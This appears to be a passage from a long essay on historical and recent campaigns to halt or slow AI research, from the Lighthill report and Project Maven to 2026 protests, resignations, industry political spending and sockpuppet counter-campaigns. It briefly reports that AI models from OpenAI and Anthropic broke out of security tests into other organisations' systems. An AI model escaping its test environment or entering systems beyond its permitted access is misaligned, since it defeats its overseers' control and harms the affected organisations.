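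This doesn't quite clear Minsky. He had been making the same arguments in public since the late 1950s, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these had hurt the field well before the book came out. Olazaran also belongs to a school of sociology that refuses to explain the outcome of a scientific dispute by saying that one side was right. That seems too strict here, because progress on the machines really had stalled. The book probably did more to make the retreat respectable, and to discourage anyone from going back, than to start it.

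A few people, such as Stephen Grossberg, continued working alone on neural networks through the 1970s. In the 1980s researchers popularised back-propagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how each connection should change, including those in the hidden layers. Computers had also become much more powerful. Within a few years neural networks were respectable again, and they are the basis of the systems that AGI campaigners now want to stop.

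### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, wanted an expensive American computer. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had never worked on AI, for an independent opinion. He spent about two months reading and writing to researchers. In 1973 the council published his survey, with comments from four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues).

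Lighthill divided AI research into three parts. He saw some respectable progress in advanced automation, such as reading printed characters, and in using computers to study the nervous system. The third part, general-purpose work on robots, language and problem solving, was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill thought it had achieved very little, and he doubted that AI was a coherent field.

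His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. A program searching for a solution must consider combinations of possible steps, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the size of the problem. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. Programs coped only when people had supplied a lot of knowledge about the particular problem, which undermined the claim that they were generally intelligent. He also held the field's predictions against it, since respected scientists had written to him in 1972 about machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000.

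Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025). The overview that now accompanies the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

It is less clear how much of this Lighthill caused. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him before he began. The council was already worried about results and costs, so the report may have given it a public reason to do what it was inclined to do anyway. Members of the Edinburgh department were also quarrelling over administration and access to computers. One of its leading members, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill in print, leaving its founder, Donald Michie, to defend it. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974 and later did important work on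 computer vision.

Some AI research continued throughout, and large-scale funding returned after a review in September 1982, as part of a national computing programme called Alvey. Japan had recently announced an ambitious programme, and the fear of falling behind helped to reverse the cuts that had followed the charge that AI research had little value. Lighthill, unrepentant, wrote in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, partly because the university had sidelined Michie.

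In both countries the critics had advantages that today's campaigners lack. A few public agencies held most of the money, and they could move it to an alternative that looked better, which in Minsky's case was his own approach to AI. The charge was also plausible, because the machines couldn't do much. It would be very hard to persuade anyone now that AI can't do much. Even so, both campaigns only paused the work, for between one and two decades.

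### Killer robots at KAIST

Campaigners could object to military AI even if the technology worked. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company that had made cluster munitions. The Korea Times reported that the centre would join the global competition to develop autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without human control.

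On 4 April more than 50 AI researchers in 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST. They would not visit it, host its staff or work on its research programmes until it promised not to develop weapons without "meaningful human control". KAIST answered within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president said it had no intention of developing killer robots and would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without such control. The organiser, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, called off the boycott the following week.

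The campaign succeeded unusually quickly, but KAIST gave up very little. It said it had never planned such weapons, and its pledge allowed any military system under sufficient human control. The centre stayed open. Walsh had at first doubted the president's answer because he had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. The Korea Times (2018) confirmed that one of the centre's four main tasks was to develop software for steering an unmanned submarine. The software could go into a weapon, but is not one itself. The researchers could not inspect the work, so they had to rely on KAIST's assurances.

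KAIST's critics also gave up little by boycotting it, and the university needed them because research universities depend on visitors, joint projects and their standing with foreign colleagues. The same boycott would hardly have affected an arms company.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's own staff applied the pressure in the other case from 2018. The company had signed a contract in September 2017 to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed this in March 2018. About 4,000 employees then signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. The Intercept (2018) reported that more than 700 academics wrote in support. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

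The following week Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons (Castelino 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). The staff had now won on both the contract and the company's general policy. They were expensive to replace, rivals were keen to hire them, and many had joined Google believing it was a force for good. This is close to the LessWrong commenter's 2012 proposal that programmers refuse unsafe work.

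Maven continued without Google, which had been one of several subcontractors to the main contractor, ECS Federal. Palantir, a data company that was happy to work for the military, took over much of the work, and by 2024 it had a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven. Google's withdrawal changed who did the research and perhaps delayed it. That could satisfy people who objected on moral grounds to working on it themselves, but not those who thought the technology would make war more dangerous.

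The pledge did not last either. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In 2026 it signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon. Staff protested again, but their leverage now looked limited, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The strength of a company's promise to its employees depends on their bargaining position, and Google had been laying people off in the years since the pledge.

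A contract can also protect a project from this kind of pressure. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a contract worth about $1.2 billion, known as Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Israeli officials said at the time that its terms prevented the companies from ending the service because of a boycott or refusing it to particular government bodies. Employees protested for years, and in April 2024 some occupied Google offices in New York and California. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract.

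The two disputes differed in other ways, including the amount of money and how much dissent Google's managers would tolerate, but the contract terms matter by themselves. In 2018 Google could satisfy its staff by not renewing the contract. With Nimbus, even a sympathetic manager would have had to break a contract with a government. Staff who want to veto such work need to act before the company signs, when they may not know that a deal exists.

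### A pause that few signatories expected

KAIST's critics and Google's staff objected to one use of AI. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit headed by Max Tegmark, published an open letter about the technology itself. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months and to use the time to develop shared safety procedures. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. More than 50,000 people signed within two months.

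The letter failed on its own terms because no leading laboratory announced such a pause and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, its most famous signatory, launched his own AI company that July.

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of the letter's early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he disagreed with almost every line. Most respondents did not share the letter's fear of an apocalypse and were more worried about misinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power. They signed to get developers, regulators and the public to pay attention, and because they thought the letter's general direction was right.

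Those who replied may not be typical, but the finding still helps in judging how much the letter could have achieved. An executive who read it would have seen hundreds of experts demanding a halt, when many of them would privately have settled for much less. One of those experts, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and believed they had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know.

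The letter was more successful as publicity. It started a public argument about whether AI might be dangerous enough to stop. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they kept building AI. Signing such a statement commits a company to very little as long as nobody specifies what should follow from it.

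### Hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their work immediately. A few days later, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, taking vitamins and electrolytes. Several technology publications covered the strikes, but neither company responded, according to Morgan (2026).

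Reichstadter had been on hunger strike before, for two weeks in 2022 outside a Florida mayor's office over climate change. But AI companies don't depend on voters as a mayor does, and few of their customers or investors were likely to leave over a hunger strike. The strikers could have succeeded by persuading the staff who walked past them every day, but if any were persuaded, none resigned over it publicly at the time. The strikes had two main participants, so they are also weak evidence of what a larger protest of the same kind would do.

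### What changed in 2026

A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Days later Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three other organisations during its tests. The strikers had been unable to bring about a pause, but these disclosures led both companies to pause some evaluations while they added safeguards.

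Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". More than 100 million people had seen the posts by the next morning, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

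Coxon's complaints were milder than the headlines. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to skip steps. He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He wanted the companies to coordinate, and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

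Jacob Coxon was hard to dismiss as a promoter of Anthropic because he had left before any of his shares in the company vested, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported. Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill everyone in the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said that the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The scientists who had been building mirror life were persuasive for a similar reason, but they had stopped their work.

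#### Attention

The clearest change was in public interest. PauseAI's chief executive told a reporter that the group's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation, according to an article carried by Formosa Deportiva. The group held protests in Paris, London and Berlin. These are the group's own figures, and a few hundred volunteers are not many, but a nearly sevenfold increase is too large to be random variation.

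The pollster David Shor found that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, though AI was still far from their main concern. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after the pollsters reminded them of competition from China.

Much of the new interest had little to do with extinction. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said that handing out leaflets at a London tube station had never been easier. The people who stopped to talk were worried about children's thinking skills and careless work at the office, and younger people mentioned "killing everyone" more often. In Scotland, the supporter list of a charity better known for defending the green belt grew from 400 to 4,000 as it fought plans for data centres. This looks much like the mixture of grievances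 that Geoffrey Miller predicted in 2023, although mass unemployment had not arrived.

#### Stated positions

In July several leading figures in the AI industry signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that would have been surprising a few years earlier. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. The signatories said that society might need the option of buying time to deal with the risks, and warned that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Amodei went further in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for a joint slowdown.

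Coxon can't have caused the July statement, which came out two months before he resigned. He may have made the September essay more urgent, but Amodei had wanted AI companies to cooperate since at least 2017. Coxon thought the incidents had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a pace. The statement and the essay both propose a slowdown that depends on other companies, so a company can endorse them and go on as before until the others agree.

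Politicians changed their positions faster. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had become convinced of the danger by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. After Coxon resigned, Soares went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six came in with questions. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI, one senator asked whether Congress should simply ban AI systems from building better versions of themselves. But President Trump said in the autumn that he wanted the companies to police themselves.

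#### Law

The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He and Casar introduced it later that month as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits it treats as precursors, and would set up a federal department for AI. By early December, Congress had not passed it, and Casar was talking about a narrower ban on AI that improves itself as a priority for the next Congress.

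In the meantime, officials used existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission investigated Anthropic and OpenAI, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about Hugging Face, and an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the same incident. Those cases could become expensive and push companies to contain their models better. But they concern break-ins that have already happened, and a company can respond by improving its security without giving up on superintelligence.

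#### Development

The work continued. In August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that the hacking ability of its next model, Astra, would reach the "Critical" danger level in the company's safety rules. It released Astra that autumn and an improved version by November. Anthropic released two stronger Claude models on 9 November, just over two months after Coxon left. Later that month Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, after warning investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity".

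A few people did stop working on AI. Robert O'Callahan resigned from a Google team that was designing faster and cheaper AI chips, because he thought AI was already progressing too quickly. The companies may also have delayed some models for reasons they did not publish. But no pause is visible from outside, and the only work that either company definitely stopped was some of its testing.

By December the campaigners had gained more volunteers and won over some members of Congress, and a chief executive had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. Three months is too short a time to call the 2026 campaign a failure. Cambridge took about half a year to settle a dispute over one laboratory, and the virologists' critics waited three years after the ferret experiments for the funding pause. Still, it would be unreasonable to treat a hearing or an essay as equivalent to stopping a training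 run.

### Do accidents persuade better than warnings?

People had been making Coxon's argument for more than a decade, and most of the public ignored it until AI systems broke into computers. Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, had already argued that a lasting ban on advanced AI research may be humanity's best chance of survival, and that people are unlikely to support one until they have seen AI do harm. On this view, ordinary safety work could be counterproductive, because preventing small accidents removes the warnings that might have led to a ban. They suggest that it may be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

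Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, reply that this would let people come to serious harm now for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt it would work. If an accident kills a few people, the companies can call it a technical fault and fix it. If an accident is nearly as bad as the catastrophe, it may be too late to do anything. An advanced system might also behave well until it was powerful enough not to have to, and then there would be no useful accident.

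The events of 2026 support part of the original argument. An incident that killed nobody got more attention from Congress than years of papers and open letters. The 2014 laboratory accidents in the United States had a similar effect on gain-of-function research.

Still, PauseAI's sign-ups jumped most after a warning, Coxon's resignation, which brought in several times as many volunteers as the Hugging Face incident had. Other researchers who resigned over safety had gone largely unnoticed, and he might have too a year earlier, so the incident probably made people readier to believe him. This is a single case, and nobody can separate the effect of the resignation from that of the incident. But neither the incident nor the earlier warnings seem to have been enough alone.

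People also had to be able to explain the incident. Casar had already read about superintelligence, so he had a way to understand the break-in. The witnesses at the Senate hearing included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two groups that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The philosophers' argument implies that this kind of safety work might make a ban less likely, but in 2026 it helped senators see the break-ins as more than a configuration error. A movement that had given up safety work to wait for accidents would have had fewer experts to send to the hearing.

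It would also have had less credibility. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that nobody can convincingly use an accident to argue for safety after doing nothing to prevent it. If it came out that campaigns had let one happen on purpose, the public would have good reason to blame them, and AI companies would make sure people did.

Their own proposal has the same weakness. They would rather use anger about lost jobs, since unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch and unions can organise across borders. But they think gradual job losses might never provoke enough anger, so campaigners might have to support faster automation in the short run. They accept that some people would then have to push for automation while others organised the workers it hurt, and that the plan could collapse if the public learned of it. They don't explain how a movement with thousands of volunteers would keep the plan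 secret. Speeding up automation may also be unnecessary, since 80 per cent of American voters already expect AI to cause widespread job losses within ten years.

No one yet knows how bad an accident would have to be to lead to a ban. The break-ins of 2026 led to a bill, several investigations and better security at two companies. An accident that killed people might lead to much more, but it might equally lead to a narrow rule about whatever had gone wrong. The laboratory accidents of 2014, for example, led to a pause that covered only three kinds of virus.

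## Why well-funded and open projects are hard to discredit

People who challenge AI systems already in use also often win only a narrow concession. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 disputes between critics of an AI system and the institutions responsible for it, to find out how institutions resist their critics and why some critics succeed anyway.

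To find cases, the researchers searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "sue", which returned 296 results. They added disputes from news coverage and two earlier academic studies, and after some filtering had 87 candidates. They kept those where identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable company or public body, and stopped collecting when they were learning nothing new from further cases.

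Studying publicized disputes is a good way to learn what forms resistance takes, but it doesn't show how often critics win. The researchers could find only disputes that had attracted reporters, lawyers or regulators, so they missed complaints that institutions settled quietly or ignored until people gave up. Most of the cases also concern finished products with identifiable victims, whereas critics of dangerous research are usually trying to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet.

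Pi and colleagues sort the institutions' responses into six kinds:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada claimed that the chatbot that had misinformed a customer was "a separate legal entity" |
| Denying or playing down the harm | An official of the eating disorder charity NEDA accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting who can complain, and where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it because it was based in New York |
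| Defending the system | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the algorithm that set British A-level grades in 2020 "robust" |
| Keeping information secret | Idaho called its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets a trade secret |
| Conceding a little, or late | Arkansas restored benefits to individual claimants but resisted an audit of the whole system |

Some of these responses failed. A court rejected Clearview's argument, and the British government dropped the grading algorithm within days. But even a losing argument can prolong a dispute for years. The people who challenged Idaho's formula won a settlement in 2017, but the state still had not fully carried it out in 2026, fourteen years into the dispute.

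The researchers also found five factors that influenced the outcomes. Critics did better when they could trace a concrete harm to a particular institution, when they formed coalitions and attracted publicity, when the institution had a cheap alternative, and when a court or regulator could enforce a decision. The fifth factor was how critics framed the problem. Teachers in Houston, whose employer rated them with a secret formula, argued that they had a right to a fair procedure instead of disputing the formula's accuracy, and won a favourable settlement.

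Strength in one factor could not make up for the lack of another. The disputes that ended within a year involved immediate harm and an institution that could easily do something else, such as returning to teachers' assessments of their pupils. The 2023 pause letter had famous signatories and worldwide publicity, but the harm it warned of was in the future, and it asked companies to suspend their main business. Campaigns against AGI nearly always have both problems.

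### What money buys

A well-funded project can replace people who leave. Other contractors took over Google's share of Project Maven, and when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company lost only one researcher, who had worked there for four months. Replacement gets harder when many people object at once. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. If a few hundred of the most experienced had refused to work until their employers agreed to pace development, the companies could not have replaced them quickly at any salary.

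Money also attracts customers who want binding contracts. A contract like the one for Project Nimbus somewhat limits a company's freedom, but managers can cite it when their own staff object to the work.

A well-funded company can use lawyers to make criticism expensive. *The Influence Machine* reports that while OpenAI was changing from a nonprofit into a for-profit company, it served subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, on the leaders of groups that opposed the change. A sheriff's deputy brought one to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which campaigns for AI laws. OpenAI may have had a legitimate legal reason to ask for the documents, but a company of its size can easily afford such a dispute, while a small charity has to take people off other work.

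A government is the most valuable ally because it can replace supporters that have left. By 2001, animal rights activists had frightened commercial banks away from Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. The Bank of England gave the company an account that year, and when its insurer also left, the government insured it. The activists had used threats and violence, so the banks were not responding to reputation alone. But the company survived because ministers thought its work mattered.

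American AI executives have tried to secure political allies in advance, mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, as did each of the two founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. A second group, Innovation Council, planned to spend $100 million on Republican candidates. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found no information about the group's donors, but did find pages, later taken offline, describing worries about job losses, energy use and safety as "hoaxes".

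The advertisements these groups paid for often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns before the November elections. One praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". By helping candidates from both parties, the industry will have allies in Congress whichever party wins.

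Political spending doesn't always achieve its aim. Leading the Future spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety law called the RAISE Act, but the group later endorsed the act. A large budget also doesn't protect a project that one official controls. The virus-hunting programme DEEP VZN had a $125 million budget but depended on a single agency.

### Anthropic's share sale

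Warnings about catastrophe do not seem to frighten investors. Anthropic had no trouble selling shares in the autumn of 2026, even though Coxon's posts had drawn more than 100 million views, one of the company's senior researchers had agreed with him, and the company itself had warned prospective investors about existential risk.

Anthropic went public on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon's posts. The Associated Press reported, under the headline *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each. The total, about $81 billion, was more than 5,000 times the investment in Vicarious that had alarmed LessWrong users in 2012. The share price rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. It fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45 per cent above the offer price.

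Coxon had asked for a coordinated slowdown, not an investor boycott, so the sale doesn't show that a boycott would fail. The shares might also have sold for more without him. But after the sale, it seems very unlikely that fear of extinction alone would cut off an AI company's capital. Most buyers presumably expected to make money before any catastrophe, or didn't expect one. An investor who did expect one could still reason that refusing to buy would change nothing, since someone else would buy the shares.

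The sale also made Anthropic's funding harder to withdraw. A private backer who loses confidence can refuse to pay for the next stage of a project, but a shareholder who regrets buying Anthropic can only sell to another investor. The company keeps the money it received for the shares and could spend it for years while its reputation got worse.

However, a listed company is more exposed in other ways. Its share price reacts visibly to bad news, and a long fall would make it harder to raise more money or keep employees who are paid partly in shares. The companies that gave in to boycotts in Brayden King's research were also listed, though what they conceded was usually much less than giving up their main product.

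### The campaign against the critics

Money can also pay for a counter-campaign to discredit a project's critics. Tyler Johnston's article, published in September 2026 by the newsletter Model Republic, is the most detailed attempt to trace one. Using AI tools, he collected over 10,000 X posts through keyword searches, identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates, and sorted their arguments into nine types.

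Some accounts linked AI safety to the "woke left", and others attacked the testing group METR. Several called effective altruism a "doomer cult". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and its donors fund much AI safety work.) Others argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. These arguments all predated Coxon's resignation, but each spiked right after it.

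Johnston attributes much of the activity to overlapping groups connected with the industry and the government. He names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the *All-In* podcast. He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think the fear of AI is corporate hype.

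The post counts are weaker evidence of coordination than they look. Coxon's resignation was the biggest AI story of the year, so posts against AI safety would have risen sharply even if nobody had organised them. Johnston chose the accounts he counted because they were making these attacks, and the article describes no similar count for safety advocates. The same search among safety advocates would probably find a similar spike and a similar network of donors and friends.

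Johnston is also a party to the dispute, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies. OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025. He admits that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism. But he argues that the same accusation applies equally to the accusers, and the public record of who funds Leading the Future supports at least that claim.

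It is hard to tell how well the counter-campaign worked. Johnston thought it was succeeding in many ways, since the White House had reposted a call for "Americanism, not effective altruism" and President Trump had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares Johnston's worries about AI, wrote in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the campaign was seeing "diminishing returns" because the public was becoming more worried anyway. Both could be right, because the industry can lose the argument with voters and still avoid regulation if it keeps the support of the president and enough of Congress.

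### Fake critics

The evidence of deception is stronger for Build American AI, a nonprofit that the super PAC Leading the Future funds and that does not have to disclose its donors. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Johnston, linked the super PAC to several anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its papers of incorporation. In October it began posting constantly about AI and arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", who had started posting about AI the same day and claimed to have quit his job to warn people about the technology.

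A company might welcome a critic like the account "Jonathan Doomer", because such a critic is easy to dismiss. The newsletter Obsolete reports that two weeks before the Molotov attack on Sam Altman's home, the account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". In another post, it boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog the cooling systems of their data centres.

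In June 2026 Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several of the accounts, Transformer reported. Leading the Future had given a similar explanation that spring, after Johnston reported that a contractor was using invented AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. The group said that the contractor had acted without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement. No public evidence proves that anyone senior ordered either operation. But a group that pays vendors to attack its opponents has little excuse for their deception if it doesn't check their methods.

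The accounts may not have reached many people. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says that almost nobody except Leading the Future's affiliates shared the accounts' posts. Even so, the accounts show that critics can be discredited by lies they never told. PauseAI can forbid its members to exaggerate or threaten anyone, but it can't control an account that somebody else set up to sound like a member.

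Build American AI also bought support that was real but less spontaneous than it appeared. It claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up, about a dollar a name. Marketing agencies offered influencers fees such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI.

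These tactics lost the industry some goodwill among its own employees, whom it needs. OpenAI employees raised concerns with the company's global affairs team about its links to Leading the Future, and at a tense meeting in May they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to explain them. On 1 June OpenAI said that it did not direct the super PAC and that no outside political group represented its views. But the executive director of Build American AI had told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied this.

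Over the same weeks, OpenAI stopped supporting an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and it endorsed a much stronger bill. The staff's complaints may have contributed, although Transformer reports only that the change came after them.

Safety advocates have undisclosed donors as well. Public First Action, the main group funding candidates who favour AI regulation, presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech". Its only confirmed major donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million. *The Influence Machine* reports that at least $5.5 million the group passed to super PACs came from donors it hasn't named.

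### What the counter-campaigners say

The people attacking AI safety groups think they are exposing a campaign to discredit the whole AI industry. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made this argument in November 2025, accusing Open Philanthropy of paying for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans, and blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and gaining its benefits.

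The poll is weak evidence, because the two countries differ in far more than their charities. A stronger version of the argument appeared after Coxon resigned. *Follow the Power*, an Amuse on X piece by the conservative writer Alexander Muse, uses a list of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2025 the fund recommended $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Leaders of both groups shared Coxon's first post within about 15 minutes.

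Tallinn had also led Anthropic's first large funding round, in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose investment in Vicarious had prompted the LessWrong thread nine years earlier, invested in that round too. Muse concludes that the safety groups "grew from the same financial soil" as the company they warn about, and that people should ask whether the groups are independent before listening to their predictions.

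He thinks the companies want the government to bind competitors who won't slow down voluntarily. A leading company "has every reason to praise a drawbridge", since it is already inside. Open models would be hit hardest, because nobody can recall or monitor them after release, and a rule that requires developers to do so would exclude open models without mentioning them. The newsletter Dossier more bluntly accuses Dario Amodei of trying to build an "AI cartel".

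Muse admits that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post. He thinks many of the researchers are sincere, but says that "sincerity is not the test". This partly answers Scott Alexander's point that their fears are older than their companies, because a sincere person can still ask for a law that enriches their employer.

He and Sacks also suspected that the publicity was organised, because *The Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's thread. Strom (2026) shared the suspicion in *What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?* but accepted that the danger might be real. They were at least partly right. The news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm with AI safety clients had been working with Coxon on media appearances. The site said it had seen an email in which the firm tried to book him an interview on 9 September. Coxon had answered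 "Not at all" when a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with third parties, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

An email from the day after the resignation doesn't prove that the firm planned it. Whistleblowers often need help when hundreds of journalists call at once, and accepting it isn't wrong. But if the report is accurate, Coxon's answer was misleading, and it gave his opponents something true to use against him. He could have said that he had help with interviews and that nobody had told him what to say.

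The funding argument justifies demanding that safety groups name their donors, but not rejecting their claims about AI, because a group's funding doesn't affect whether its claims are true. The same argument would also discredit Leading the Future, whose largest donors own or run AI companies.

### What openness protects

An open project publishes its plans, methods or code so that outsiders can check or copy them. This openness can protect the project in two ways, neither of which requires much money.

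In Allport and Postman's formula, the spread of a rumour depends on the importance of its subject and the ambiguity of the evidence. A laboratory can't do much about importance, since its neighbours will care about the work anyway, but it can reduce ambiguity by publishing its plans, provided the neighbours believe what it publishes.

The best-known attempt to protect research through openness is in British animal research. For years, many universities and drug companies said as little as possible about their animal experiments, partly because activists had attacked researchers. In May 2014, 72 organisations signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research. They promised to explain when, how and why they used animals, to give journalists and the public more information and more ways to learn about the work, and to report on their progress every year. More than 120 organisations have since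 signed. Undercover footage is less likely to damage an institution that already shows its animal rooms on its website.

Surveys don't show that the Concordat made the public more favourable. In Ipsos MORI polls for the government, about two-thirds of British adults could accept animal experiments for medical research if there was no alternative, both in early 2014 and in 2018. Violent attacks on researchers became rarer, but the decline began before the Concordat, after new laws in 2005 and a wave of arrests in 2007. Openness may have prevented some rumours or kept support from falling, which polls like these can't detect. It doesn't seem to have caused the collapse in support that secretive institutions had feared.

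The second protection is that other people can continue a project with published code if its original developers leave. Ben Goertzel released his AGI project, OpenCog, as open-source software in 2008, two years before he rejected the Singularity Institute's "scary idea". Even if a campaigner had persuaded every funder and programmer to abandon it, anyone with a copy of the code could have carried on.

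According to *Snowdenizing UFAI*, Goertzel also favored openness because he thought it would speed up researchers who were willing to let others see any dangerous work they were doing, even if secretive teams took their ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted MIRI to keep its ideas about building AGI secret because an unsafe project might use them. They disagreed about who would gain more from a published design.

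Today's open-weight models are a better test than OpenCog of whether openness defeats a discrediting campaign, because nobody seems to have mounted a serious campaign against OpenCog and it has not produced an AGI. A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If campaigners disgraced a developer the day after it released a model's weights, every copy would still work. But they could still stop the developer from training a better model, which takes far more money than copying a file.

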